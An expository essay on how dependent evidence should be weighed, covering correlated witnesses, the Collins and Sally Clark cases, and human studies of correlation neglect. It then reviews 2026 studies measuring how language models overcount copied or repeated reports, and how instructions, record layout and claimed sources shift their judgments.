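Simple multiplication uses the ratio the second item would have on its own. This is correct if the first item does not change the probability of the second, both when we assume that H is true and when we assume that H is false. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, warn that people often confuse it with plain independence, which assumes nothing about H.

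Suppose two strangers each saw whether a man entered a building, and each is right 80% of the time. Before either speaks, the chance that he entered is 50%, and so is the chance that the second witness will say he did. If the first witness says he entered, the chance that the second will agree rises to 68%, because it is now more likely that he did. The two reports are therefore not independent when we don't know whether he entered. If we did know, hearing one witness's answer would not change the probability of the other's, so it is correct to multiply the likelihood ratios of the two reports. Each has a ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%), which gives a combined ratio of 16.

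Plain independence does not guarantee that multiplying likelihood ratios works either. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight, and the hypothesis is that they show the same face. Heads on the first coin has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does heads on the second. The tosses are independent and the product of the ratios is 1, yet the two heads together prove the hypothesis.

A vague alternative hypothesis can also create dependence. "Somebody else left the stain" covers both strangers and the suspect's brother. A match at one place in the DNA makes the brother more likely to be the source, which makes a match at the next place more likely. Multiplying frequencies for strangers then overstates the evidence against the suspect unless the court has ruled the brother out.

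### Three witnesses who conferred

Suppose three witnesses say they saw the defendant near the scene. Each statement would have a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own, and the prior odds are 1 to 10. If the statements are conditionally independent, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the posterior odds are 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 86%. But the witnesses discussed their accounts with one another before the police interviewed them, so they may share a mistake.

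Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula from the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler for such cases. If the errors in k reports all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the reports are worth this many independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that the witnesses all make the same error. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to stray from the truth. If each estimate has an error with variance σ², the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. The average of k estimates with correlated errors has a larger variance, σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, because each error is correlated with the k − 1 others. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

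With three witnesses and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 3/2.2, or about 1.36 witnesses. Since they agree, the combined likelihood ratio is 4 to the power of 1.36, or about 6.6. The posterior odds are 0.66 to 1, a probability of about 40%.

| Correlation between errors | Independent witnesses they are worth | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 64 | 86% |
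| 0.2 | 2.14 | 19.5 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 10.1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 6.6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 29% |

Adding more witnesses of the same kind soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1.67 (1/0.6) independent witnesses, and could raise the probability only to about 50%.

The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, that all the witnesses are equally accurate, and that every pair has the same correlation. Yes-or-no answers do not fit the first assumption. Shao and colleagues give an exact calculation for yes-or-no reports that repeat, with occasional errors, what a shared source said. For three agreeing witnesses who are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, their model gives a combined ratio of about 5.6 and a probability of 36%. The approximation is close enough here, and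 much closer than the 86% that comes from treating the witnesses as independent. Counting the three as a single witness would give 29%, which is too low because the second and third still add some evidence.

In practice, nobody can measure the correlation between three particular witnesses, but a court could try a range of values, as with priors. Any value between 0.4 and 0.8 leaves the probability between 33% and 50%, so the court could conclude that these witnesses don't settle the case without agreeing on how much they had influenced one another.

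### When dependence makes evidence stronger

Dependence can also make a second item of evidence stronger than it would be alone. Suppose the person who robbed a warehouse must have had both a van and a key. Among innocent workers, 20% have a van, 20% have a key, and only 2% have both, because the drivers have the vans and the office staff have the keys. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 5 on its own. Multiplying gives 25, but the true ratio for a worker with both is 1/0.02, or 50. Once we know the suspect has a van, the key has a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 5.

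Schum and Martin call evidence facilitative when one item makes another more telling. In their example, one witness finds the defendant's revolver beside the victim's body in the defendant's flat, and another heard what sounded like a revolver shot from the window. The sound alone might have been something else, but the revolver makes it stronger evidence of a shot. They also found mathematically that ignoring the overlap between two items can lead people to undervalue the second, depending on how credible the witnesses are. When two witnesses report the same event, double counting is most serious if the first is highly credible, because the second then adds almost nothing.

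The correlation formula also covers witnesses who tend to err in opposite directions. Their correlation is negative, and three witnesses with a correlation of −0.2 are worth five independent ones. A judge who discounts every related item would therefore sometimes be wrong. Dependence can strengthen or weaken the combined evidence, depending on whether the items coincide more or less often than chance would predict under each hypothesis.

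### People v. Collins

On 18 June 1964, someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley in Los Angeles and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blonde hair running away. A neighbour, John Bass, saw a woman with a dark blonde ponytail leave the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested a married couple, Malcolm and Janet Collins, who broadly fitted these descriptions. At the trial, Brooks could not identify Janet, and the defence challenged Bass's identification of Malcolm.

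The prosecutor then called a mathematics instructor from a state college to explain that the probability of several independent events is the product of their separate probabilities. As Justice Sullivan (1968), in *People v. Collins*, recounts in the California Supreme Court's opinion, the instructor could not say how common yellow cars were, so the prosecutor supplied the figures himself:

| Trait | Prosecutor's figure |
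|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |
| All six multiplied | 1 in 12,000,000 |

The prosecutor offered no evidence for any of these probabilities. He called them conservative, told the jury that the real chance was "something like one in a billion", and invited the jurors to substitute their own estimates. The jury convicted both defendants after five ballots.

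The product would have been wrong even if every figure had been right. Sullivan points out that most men with beards also have moustaches, so the frequency of beards should be multiplied by the frequency of moustaches among bearded men. If nearly all bearded men have moustaches, about 1 man in 10 has both, rather than 1 in 40, and the final figure becomes about 1 in 3 million. Other traits may overlap too, but nobody had data on how much.

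The prosecutor then transposed the conditional, presenting the product as the chance that the Collinses were innocent. To show the mistake, the court accepted his figure and calculated the chance that the area contained a second matching couple. If there were 12 million couples and at least one matched, that chance was about 41%.

The court had no firm basis for using 12 million couples in that calculation, and with 3 million its formula gives 12%. The court also assumed only that at least one couple matched. If we assume instead that the robbers themselves matched, the chance that at least one of 12 million other couples did too is about 63%. The probability that the Collinses were innocent is a different quantity, and calculating it requires the method used for the bloodstain. If 3 million other couples were each as likely as the Collinses to be the robbers, a frequency of 1 in 12 million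 would make the Collinses 80% likely to be guilty before considering any other evidence. Correcting only for the dependence between beards and moustaches would reduce this to 50%.

All these calculations assume that the robbers really had the six traits. Sullivan objects that the witnesses might have been mistaken, or that the driver might have worn a false beard. Most of the description also came from Bass. If he had been watching the wrong car, then the beard, the moustache, the ponytail and the yellow paint would all have been irrelevant at once. Multiplying the traits treated one man's account as several separate findings. The court reversed Malcolm's conviction by six votes to one. (Janet had not appealed.)

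### Sally Clark

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose first son, Christopher, died suddenly in December 1996, and whose second, Harry, died in January 1998. At her trial for murder in 1999, the paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow gave evidence about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby. A large British study had estimated the risk of SIDS at 1 in 8,543 for families with none of three risk factors. The Clarks had none of them, since nobody in the household smoked, someone earned a wage, and Clark was not a mother under 27 with an earlier child.

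When asked about the risk of two such deaths, Meadow multiplied 1 in 8,543 by itself and got about 1 in 73 million. According to the 2003 appeal judgment published by The National Archives, he told the jury that this would happen by chance about once every hundred years. He also compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a British horse race, and winning four years running. This comparison assumes that the deaths were independent, which was the point in dispute. One year's race has almost no bearing on the next, but two babies in a family share parents and a home.

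The jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected publicly that squaring the figure would be valid only if cot deaths occurred independently within families. Nobody had shown this, and there were strong reasons to doubt it, since unknown genetic or environmental factors could put both children at risk. The probability of two cot deaths is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of a second in a family that has already had one. The mathematician Ray Hill estimated in 2004 that a first cot death makes a second 5 to 10 times more likely. If so, the figure of 1 in 73 million should have been between about 1 in 15 million and 1 in 7 million.

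The 1 in 8,543 figure was also uncertain. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, a statistician's expert report for Clark's appeal, estimated that the true rate for such families could easily be three times higher. Squaring that rate would give about 1 in 9 million before any allowance for dependence. Dawid thought it hard to rule out a probability of 1 in a million or even higher. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) noted that the study had used the same data to choose the risk factors and to calculate the rate, which can bias the result. It also rejected the "once every hundred years" claim, because Meadow had applied a figure for low-risk families to every birth in the country.

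Even with the right figure, a larger problem would have remained, because the jury heard only how rare two cot deaths in one family are. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that two murders in one family are also very rare. Some newspapers committed the prosecutor's fallacy by reporting the 1 in 73 million figure as the chance that the deaths were accidental.

To show what was missing, Dawid applied Meadow's method to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered in their first year, or about 1 in 46,000. Squaring this gives about 1 in 2.15 billion, so by Meadow's reasoning two cot deaths were about 30 times more probable than two murders. This is not a good estimate either, because a parent who has killed one child is probably much more likely than average to kill another, and the murder rate covers all families while the cot death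 rate covers only low-risk ones. Hill tried to allow for dependence among both cot deaths and murders, and estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double murders by between 4.5 and 9 to 1.

If those are the only two explanations, the probability of murder before considering the medical evidence is between 10% and 18% on Hill's figures. To raise it to 95%, the medical findings would have to be roughly 85 to 170 times as probable if the babies had been murdered. Dawid gave an example with invented numbers, starting from odds of 3 to 1 in favour of cot death. Medical findings five times as probable under murder would change those to odds of 5 to 3 in favour of murder, a probability of 62.5%.

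The items of medical evidence also depended on one another, because much of the evidence came from one pathologist, Alan Williams, who had examined both babies. Before the trial, a prosecution expert accepted that the bleeding Williams had reported inside Harry's eyes almost certainly resulted from an error in preparing the slides. Such an error makes his other findings less reliable too, so the jury could not safely treat the reported injuries to the ribs, spine and eyes as independent evidence of violence.

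The evidence about the two deaths was also connected. The appeal judges doubted that the evidence about Christopher alone could have made any jury sure he was murdered. Harry's death might have resolved that doubt. But Williams had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in several parts of Harry's body, including the fluid around his brain and spine, which is normally sterile. An expert for the defence concluded that infection had probably killed him. Because Harry's death might have been natural, the case that Christopher was murdered failed too, and the court quashed both convictions in January 2003.

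The judges allowed the appeal because of the undisclosed tests, but said that the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to allow it. They suspected that the figure had a major effect on the jury, even though the trial judge had warned jurors that courts do not convict people on statistics. They also noted that Britain ran a programme to support and monitor families after a cot death, which would have been wasted effort if a second death were as improbable as Meadow's figure implied. Researchers later studied families in that programme and concluded that second and third sudden deaths in a family are rare but mostly natural, as quoted in Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*.

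### How people weigh dependent evidence

Schum and Martin tested how people combine legal testimony, including testimony that overlaps. Twenty students at Rice University spent five and a half weeks on 12 invented criminal cases. They judged the same evidence in three ways, giving first one likelihood ratio for a whole case, then one for each witness, and finally a set of detailed probabilities, such as how likely a witness was to say that the defendant was at the scene if he was there and guilty. The researchers combined the separate answers mathematically and compared the results.

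When the students had to combine a lot of evidence in their heads, they double-counted testimony that repeated what the jury would already know, but they did not do this when they answered the detailed questions. They also mishandled contradictions. In 57 of 120 judgments (48%), a student weighing a whole witness statement ignored testimony that contradicted the previous witness or treated it as support, even though the same student's answers to the detailed questions implied otherwise.

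Double counting did not make the students overconfident about whole cases. When their single overall judgment favoured guilt, the median ratio was 2, compared with 5 when the researchers multiplied the ratios for each witness and 10 when they calculated it from the detailed answers. People can therefore give a repeated item too much weight and still give the whole case too little. Because the invented cases had no correct answers, the experiment tested whether the students' judgments were consistent with one another.

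Later experiments used problems in which the overlap was easier to see. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, had people estimate an unknown number from four equally reliable signals, A, B, C and D. One group saw all four. Another saw A and three reports, which averaged A with B, A with C and A with D. The second group could recover the original signals with simple arithmetic. If A is 200 and B, C and D are each 100, each report is 150. The correct estimate is the average of the original signals, 125, but averaging the four displayed numbers gives 162.5, because A gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

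Many participants neglected the overlap, though others corrected for it. Most had the mathematical skill to find the right answer, and drawing their attention to the original signals improved their estimates considerably. This agrees with Schum and Martin's finding that detailed questions removed double counting.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested written sources instead of numbers. Across four experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion when several articles relied on one original source as when the articles relied on different ones, even just after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable. Some confidence in the repeated source is reasonable, because a journalist who cites a study may have checked it first, but that does not justify treating several articles about one study like several separate studies. Similarly,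 a note of what each of the three witnesses had said before they conferred would be more useful to a court than their later agreement.

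## Whether language models count the same evidence twice

A language model that reads three agreeing reports has to weigh how much the second and third add to the first, as a court does when three witnesses have conferred. The model may fail to detect that the reports share an origin, or it may detect this and still give them the wrong weight. Several tests from the autumn of 2026 bear on these errors. Some included an explanation of how the reports depended on one another, while others required the models to infer this from the text.

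### Reports with a stated correlation

Shao and colleagues ran the most exact of these tests. They invented 2,976 small worlds, each with a hidden state that is either 1 or 0. The prompt gives the prior probability that the state is 1, which is 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each form their own reading of the state. Each then issues three reports of that reading, which sometimes misstate it. The model receives all six reports, labelled by source, and gives the probability that the state is 1.

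Each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied only the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source, by changing how often a source is wrong and how often a report misstates what the source found. For each level of correlation, the table shows how many independent reports would count for as much as three agreeing reports from one source. The last column gives the probability that the three reports are right if the prior odds are even and there is no other evidence.

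| Correlation | Source is right | Report misstates the source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability they are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 65% |

At a correlation of 0, the source is never wrong, and each error arises separately when a report misstates the source. Three reports from this source are therefore as good as three from unrelated sources, despite sharing a label. At a correlation of 1, reports never misstate their source, so the second and third only repeat the first.

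The values in between come from the rule for combining dependent items. For example, three reports with a correlation of 0.3 might all give the state as 1. If the state is 1, this happens when the source was right and all three reports repeated it faithfully, or when the source was wrong and all three misstated it. The combined probability of these two cases is 38.7%. If the state is 0, the probability of the same three reports is 13.5%, so the likelihood ratio is 2.87. A single report has a likelihood ratio of 65% divided by 35%, or 1.86. Because 1.86 to the power of 1.70 is 2.87, the three reports are worth 1.70 independent ones.

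The prompt stated all of this, including the correlation, how often each source was right and how often reports misstated it. The models therefore did not have to discover the dependence, only to calculate with it. Shao and colleagues estimated the weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source:

| | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
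| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior in all but one or two of the 2,976 worlds. Claude Haiku 5.5 double-counted evidence. At a correlation of 1, it gave three copies of a report, on average, almost as much weight as three independent reports. Starting from even odds, that weight produces a probability of about 86% instead of the correct 65%. Haiku's answers varied a great deal, however. It gave the exact posterior in 418 of the 744 worlds at this correlation, but in 330 of the 744 the two sources contradicted each other and the correct answer was the prior.

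GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake. In 1,578 of 2,972 valid answers, it gave the prior itself, as if there had been no reports. A model like this would avoid double counting in a case file only because it gives the evidence too little weight.

Opus and Sol used reasoning mode at low effort, while Haiku and Luna ran without it, so the gap between the two pairs may be due to the reasoning as much as to the models. Haiku could still write out some working before it answered. When Shao and colleagues later told it to give only the answer, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of near-exact answers across 998 worlds fell from 375 to 75. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, two older models that anyone can download, also had to answer without writing out any working. They gave three copies weights of 3.38 and 5.51 respectively.

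Shao and colleagues also replaced one of the six reports with a new report from the same source, a word-for-word copy of an earlier report or a paraphrase of one. A label on each copy and paraphrase identified the original report. Opus and Sol gave the new report exactly the extra weight it deserved and treated the paraphrase like the copy. Haiku gave the new report between 1.2 and 2.8 times the extra weight it deserved.

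Another version, closer to what a model would face in a court case, described the strength of the dependence only in words, without exact figures. Opus and Sol still gave agreeing reports less weight when the dependence was stronger. But Opus matched the posterior calculated from the full figures in only 319 of 998 worlds and Sol in 435, whereas both matched it in all 998 when the prompt included the figures. Some mismatches were almost inevitable without them.

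### Why "count each source once" can backfire

To prevent double counting, Shao and colleagues added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, treat it as 65% reliable and ignore the source's other reports. In every world, Opus's and Sol's answers were within a tenth of a percentage point of the result this instruction implies.

At a correlation of 0, this made their answers much worse. Suppose the prior odds are even, one source reports 1, 1 and 1, and the other 0, 1 and 1, in that order. Five reports favour 1 and one favours 0, a difference of four. If all the errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is 1.86 to the power of 4, or about 12, which gives 1 a probability of 92%. Under the instruction, only the first report from each source counts. Those are a 1 and a 0, which cancel out, so the answer becomes 50%.

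The next table shows how far three simple rules are from the exact posterior, in percentage points. The figures are root mean squares, which give large errors extra weight.

| Correlation | Count all six reports | Count the earliest from each source | Count the majority view of each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, treating all reports as independent works better than keeping only each source's earliest report, even though the reports are dependent. Counting each source's majority view as one report works better than keeping the earliest at every correlation below 1, because it does not discard later reports that contradict the first.

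A model that follows the instruction takes on the error of the rule. Whether this helps depends on how large the model's own error was before:

| | Correlation 0, no instruction | Correlation 0, count once | Correlation 1, no instruction | Correlation 1, count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sol | under 1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku | 12 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Luna | 28 | 25 | 17 | 16 |

The instruction could only hurt Opus and Sol or make no difference to them. At a correlation of 0, someone who bet on whichever state these models called more likely would have been right 7 percentage points less often with the instruction. Haiku did much better with it when the reports were copies, but much worse when they were independent. Luna improved slightly at a correlation of 0, although it mostly failed to follow the instruction, giving the rule's answer in only 1 of the 415 worlds where that answer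 differed from the prior. Checking whether a model followed such an instruction therefore does not show whether its answers improved.

A gentler note said that copies add nothing, that the value of separate reports from one source depends on how they arose, and that the models should neither overcount nor undercount. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it barely helped Haiku on pure copies, where the error fell only from 18 points to 17. A general warning seems safe, but it doesn't replace knowing which reports are copies.

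### Reprints of one news story

News stories pose a harder test because readers usually see the copies without being told where they came from. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gave models short reports of false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models could not have known the answer. They accepted at most 1% of the claims without any report, and with reports they accepted true claims about invented people at almost the same rates as false ones. The results therefore show how strongly repetition persuades a model, not how well it tells truth from falsehood. A model judging a criminal case similarly has no background knowledge of who left a building on a particular night.

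The reports came from different invented outlets. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

| | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical, with a note that they share one source | Three reworded | Three reworded, with a note that they are rewrites of one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
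| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, both small models, counted reprints of a report as further evidence, and telling them that the reports were copies made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so repetition could have little further effect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increase from 64% to 76% with repetition could be due to chance.

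Yes-or-no answers exaggerate these effects, because a small change in probability can move a model from "false" to "true". But the pattern remained when the models could also answer "unsure". With that option, phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports.

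Without a note, some increase could be reasonable, especially for the differently worded reports, which could come from three reporters working independently. The clearest mistakes are therefore those that remained when a note made clear that the reports were not independent. phi4 accepted 99% of the claims after reading that the three reports were rewrites of one story, compared with 21% after a single report.

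Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. Three copies of a report should be about as convincing as one, so its acceptance rate should have returned to around 64%, but it fell to zero, even for true claims. When "unsure" was an option, the model chose it every time. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning about the reports and did not count sources at all. It also responded only to information that lowered its confidence. A false note that identical copies were independent did not significantly raise its acceptance rate.

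With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a table listing each report's outlet and original source, without instructions for using it, worked about as well as the note, and the model accepted 1% of the claims. The table worked better than the note with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted 49%, and Llama 3.2, which accepted 42%. It did not help with phi4, which accepted 88%.

Acceptance depended on the number of outlets as well as the number of reports. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Attributing identical reports to three well-known outlets, Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC, lowered acceptance to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because identical text from rival organisations looks suspicious.

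Metales and colleagues then tried to remove the copies before giving the articles to a model. Software that compares wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. Three language models had also reworded 200 articles each, and the software linked none of these. A different check measured the share of an article's names, dates, figures and quotations that did not appear in the earlier article. It caught 91% of the articles reworded by phi4 and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

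In a test with claims inserted into real news articles, phi4 received only one report from each detected group of copies. This reduced the share of false claims it accepted from 67% to 14% when the copies were reworded, but only to 34% when the rewriter had also invented new details. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. The method did not help when two outlets had agreed on the same falsehood without copying each other.

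It also identified only 11 of 63 pairs of articles based on the same press release or agency story. Such articles usually add names and figures of their own, which makes them look independent. Police summaries and expert reports are likely to look independent for the same reason.

### The same words in more records

How a file is divided into records can also change how much weight a model gives its contents. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models a disputed question with passages on both sides, and measured the probability the models assigned to each of two answers. In the main comparison, the passages on one side always contained the same 160 words in the same order, presented either as one record or as four records of 40 words each.

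When all 160 words came from one source, splitting them into four records raised the probability the models gave to the answer the words supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. When the words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. Nobody knows the correct probability for these questions, but the words did not change, so a model that responded only to the evidence would have given the same probability both times.

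Part of this effect came from the formatting, because four records have more headings and labels than one and take up more of the prompt. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with six slots in every prompt, which kept the number of headings and the length constant and varied only how many slots contained text. The effect kept its direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points.

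They also tested dependence without copying, using invented products. Four texts in different genres restated the facts of one advertising brief. Placing them in four slots instead of one raised the probability of the favoured answer by 10 to 27 points for three models and lowered it by 4 points for Mistral-7B. When the four texts came from independent sources, such as a laboratory and a panel of testers, Qwen3-8B's response depended mostly on their order. Separating the texts raised the probability by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 points in the reverse order. Small models therefore respond to several features of the layout that are unrelated to the strength of the evidence, not just to the number of slots it fills.

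Layout mattered much less in Shao and colleagues' test. Grouping the six reports by source made practically no difference to Opus or Sol, whose answers were already almost exact. It made Haiku slightly worse and Luna slightly better at a correlation of 0.3.

Liu and colleagues also prove that when the same text could have come from either one source or two, no method that reads only the text can always tell which. For example, a sentence in a police summary might record what an officer saw or repeat what a neighbour told the officer. If the summary doesn't make clear which, a better model can make a better guess, but only information from outside the summary can settle the question.

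### Claimed origin and repeated messages

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), the evidence is a suggested answer to a problem the model could try to solve itself. For example, the prompt might ask for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and say that a calculator gave 137. The study covers twelve open models and more than ten million trials.

All nine models in the main arithmetic test accepted wrong answers more often when they appeared to come from a software tool than when they came from the user. The tool's name made little difference. The models accepted a user's wrong answer more often when the user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user wrote only that they believed it was right, by a median of about 18 percentage points. No calculator was used in either case, so anyone who can write part of the prompt can make a wrong answer more persuasive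 by claiming that a calculator produced it. In the news experiment, by contrast, famous names added nothing. A claim that an instrument produced a result may influence a model more than the reputation of whoever reports it.

The models were also more easily convinced by wrong answers they were already inclined to give. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. In this less obvious form of dependence, the model and the source share an error, and the model takes their agreement as support. This could matter when one language model assesses a summary drafted by another, since Shao and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of large models are highly correlated even when different companies built them.

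Kawada and Kellis describe how a message changes a model's view with a formula that amounts to this:

new odds = (old odds)ʷ × effect of the message

Under Bayes' rule, the weight w is 1 and the effect of the message is its likelihood ratio. The nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave too little weight to their initial beliefs. With a weight of 0.5, initial odds of 100 to 1 would count as only 10 to 1.

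The formula also predicts what happens when a second message supports the same answer. Suppose the model starts at even odds, its weight is 0.5, and each message alone would raise the odds to 100 to 1. When the second message arrives, the formula shrinks the odds left by the first to 10 to 1 and then multiplies them by 100, which gives 1,000 to 1. The correct odds would be 10,000 to 1 if the messages were independent and 100 to 1 if the second merely copied the first.

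Kawada and Kellis report that two messages in a row had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and that their order mattered, as the formula predicts. In the formula, the combined effect is smaller because each new message reduces the weight of earlier information, whether the new message is a copy or an independent confirmation. The smaller effect therefore does not by itself show that a model allows for repetition. A test of repeated messages needs a matching condition with independent messages to distinguish a model that discounts copies from one that gives the first message less weight after any second message.

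Models can also recognise a problem and fail to act on it. In logic puzzles, the models went on to use 93% to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the same gap in medicine, where several publications often report on one clinical trial. It tests separately whether models recognise that publications share a trial and how they combine the publications as evidence for a claim. Its title indicates that models can recognise the connection and still give the publications too much credit. Its materials resemble a case file more closely than those of the other tests, because the publications are different documents that share some of their evidence.

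### How far the tests can be compared

The studies differ in what they tell the model, in the standard they use and in the models they test:

| | What the prompt reveals about dependence | Standard of comparison | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Which reports share a source and, in the main test, the exact correlation | Exact posterior | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol |
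| Metales and colleagues | The wording of the reports, sometimes with a note or table of sources | Response to a single report | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Liu and colleagues | Only how the text is divided into records | Response to the same words in a different layout | Open models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Kawada and Kellis | Who supposedly supplied the answer | Correct answer and Bayes' rule | Open models of up to 70 billion parameters |

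Telling a model that pieces of evidence are dependent does not ensure that it weighs them correctly. In the news experiment, phi4 and Llama 3.2 overcounted copies even when the prompt identified them as copies. The strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were tested only with the dependence fully disclosed, and not on the unlabelled reprints or the divided records. Their success with a stated correlation therefore does not show whether they would notice an unstated one. Their results with verbal descriptions of dependence provide slightly more evidence, but those prompts still specified which reports shared a source.

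### One observation in three documents

None of these tests used legal files, so we can only infer what they imply for a criminal case. Suppose a neighbour says in her witness statement that she saw the defendant leave the victim's building at ten o'clock. The police summary records that the defendant "left at about ten" but doesn't mention her. A pathologist repeats the time as background in a report, then estimates the time of death from the body's temperature.

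In the example of the three witnesses, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the prior odds are 1 to 10. Counting the sighting once makes the probability of guilt 29%, and counting it three times makes it 86%. A model that gave the three copies a combined weight of 2.9, as Haiku did on average, would reach about 85%.

This error is easier to make with this file than in most of the tests. The three documents differ in wording, author and purpose, so the repetition doesn't show up as identical text or a shared label. The summary also presents a witness's claim as fact. The sighting may seem more credible because it appears in the pathologist's report, even though the pathologist knows nothing about who left the building, much as a number became more persuasive when a user attributed it to a calculator.

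Stating the origin of the sighting in the prompt would probably help a strong model in reasoning mode, and a list of each document's sources could provide this information for the whole file. But bluntly stating that the three documents share one source might cause the opposite error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less likely to accept three copies of a report than a single report, and a model that reacted the same way here might disregard a good witness.

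An instruction to count each source once would also be hard to apply, because a single document can draw on different sources for different claims. Liu and colleagues therefore define shared origin separately for each claim, so two articles can rely on the same measurement for one claim and on independent evidence for another. In this file, the pathologist's report adds no evidence about the sighting, but a model that discarded the whole report as a repeat would lose the temperature measurement, which is new evidence about the time of death. If an officer had also seen the defendant leave, the police summary would contain a second observation, which would deserve some weight even if the officer had spoken to the neighbour first.

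The pathologist's estimate may depend partly on the neighbour's statement. Suppose the body's temperature alone put the time of death between eight and midnight, and the pathologist narrowed this to "around ten" after reading the statement. Only the wider range would then be independent of the neighbour, and treating the narrower estimate as confirmation of her account would count her evidence twice. To weigh the report correctly, a model would have to separate the original range from the narrowing, which it could do only if the report explained how the pathologist had reached the estimate.

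## How language models judge whole cases

Researchers have given language models trial transcripts, police reports and confessions to judge. Few of these cases have a known right answer, but the researchers often changed one detail and kept the rest the same, and changes in the answers can still reveal something about the models' reasoning. A study that records only verdicts can't show whether a model committed the prosecutor's fallacy or neglected a base rate, because a verdict depends on the threshold for conviction as well as on the probability of guilt.

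### Seven ways to report a bullet match

Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, gave 1,420 people a short robbery case in which a masked robber fired into the floor of a shop. Two days later, police stopped the defendant in a routine traffic check and took a 9 mm pistol from him. A firearm examiner compared the bullet from the shop with bullets test-fired from the pistol and gave his conclusion in one of seven wordings. Five of the wordings declared a match, and the other two were "inconclusive" and "cannot be excluded".

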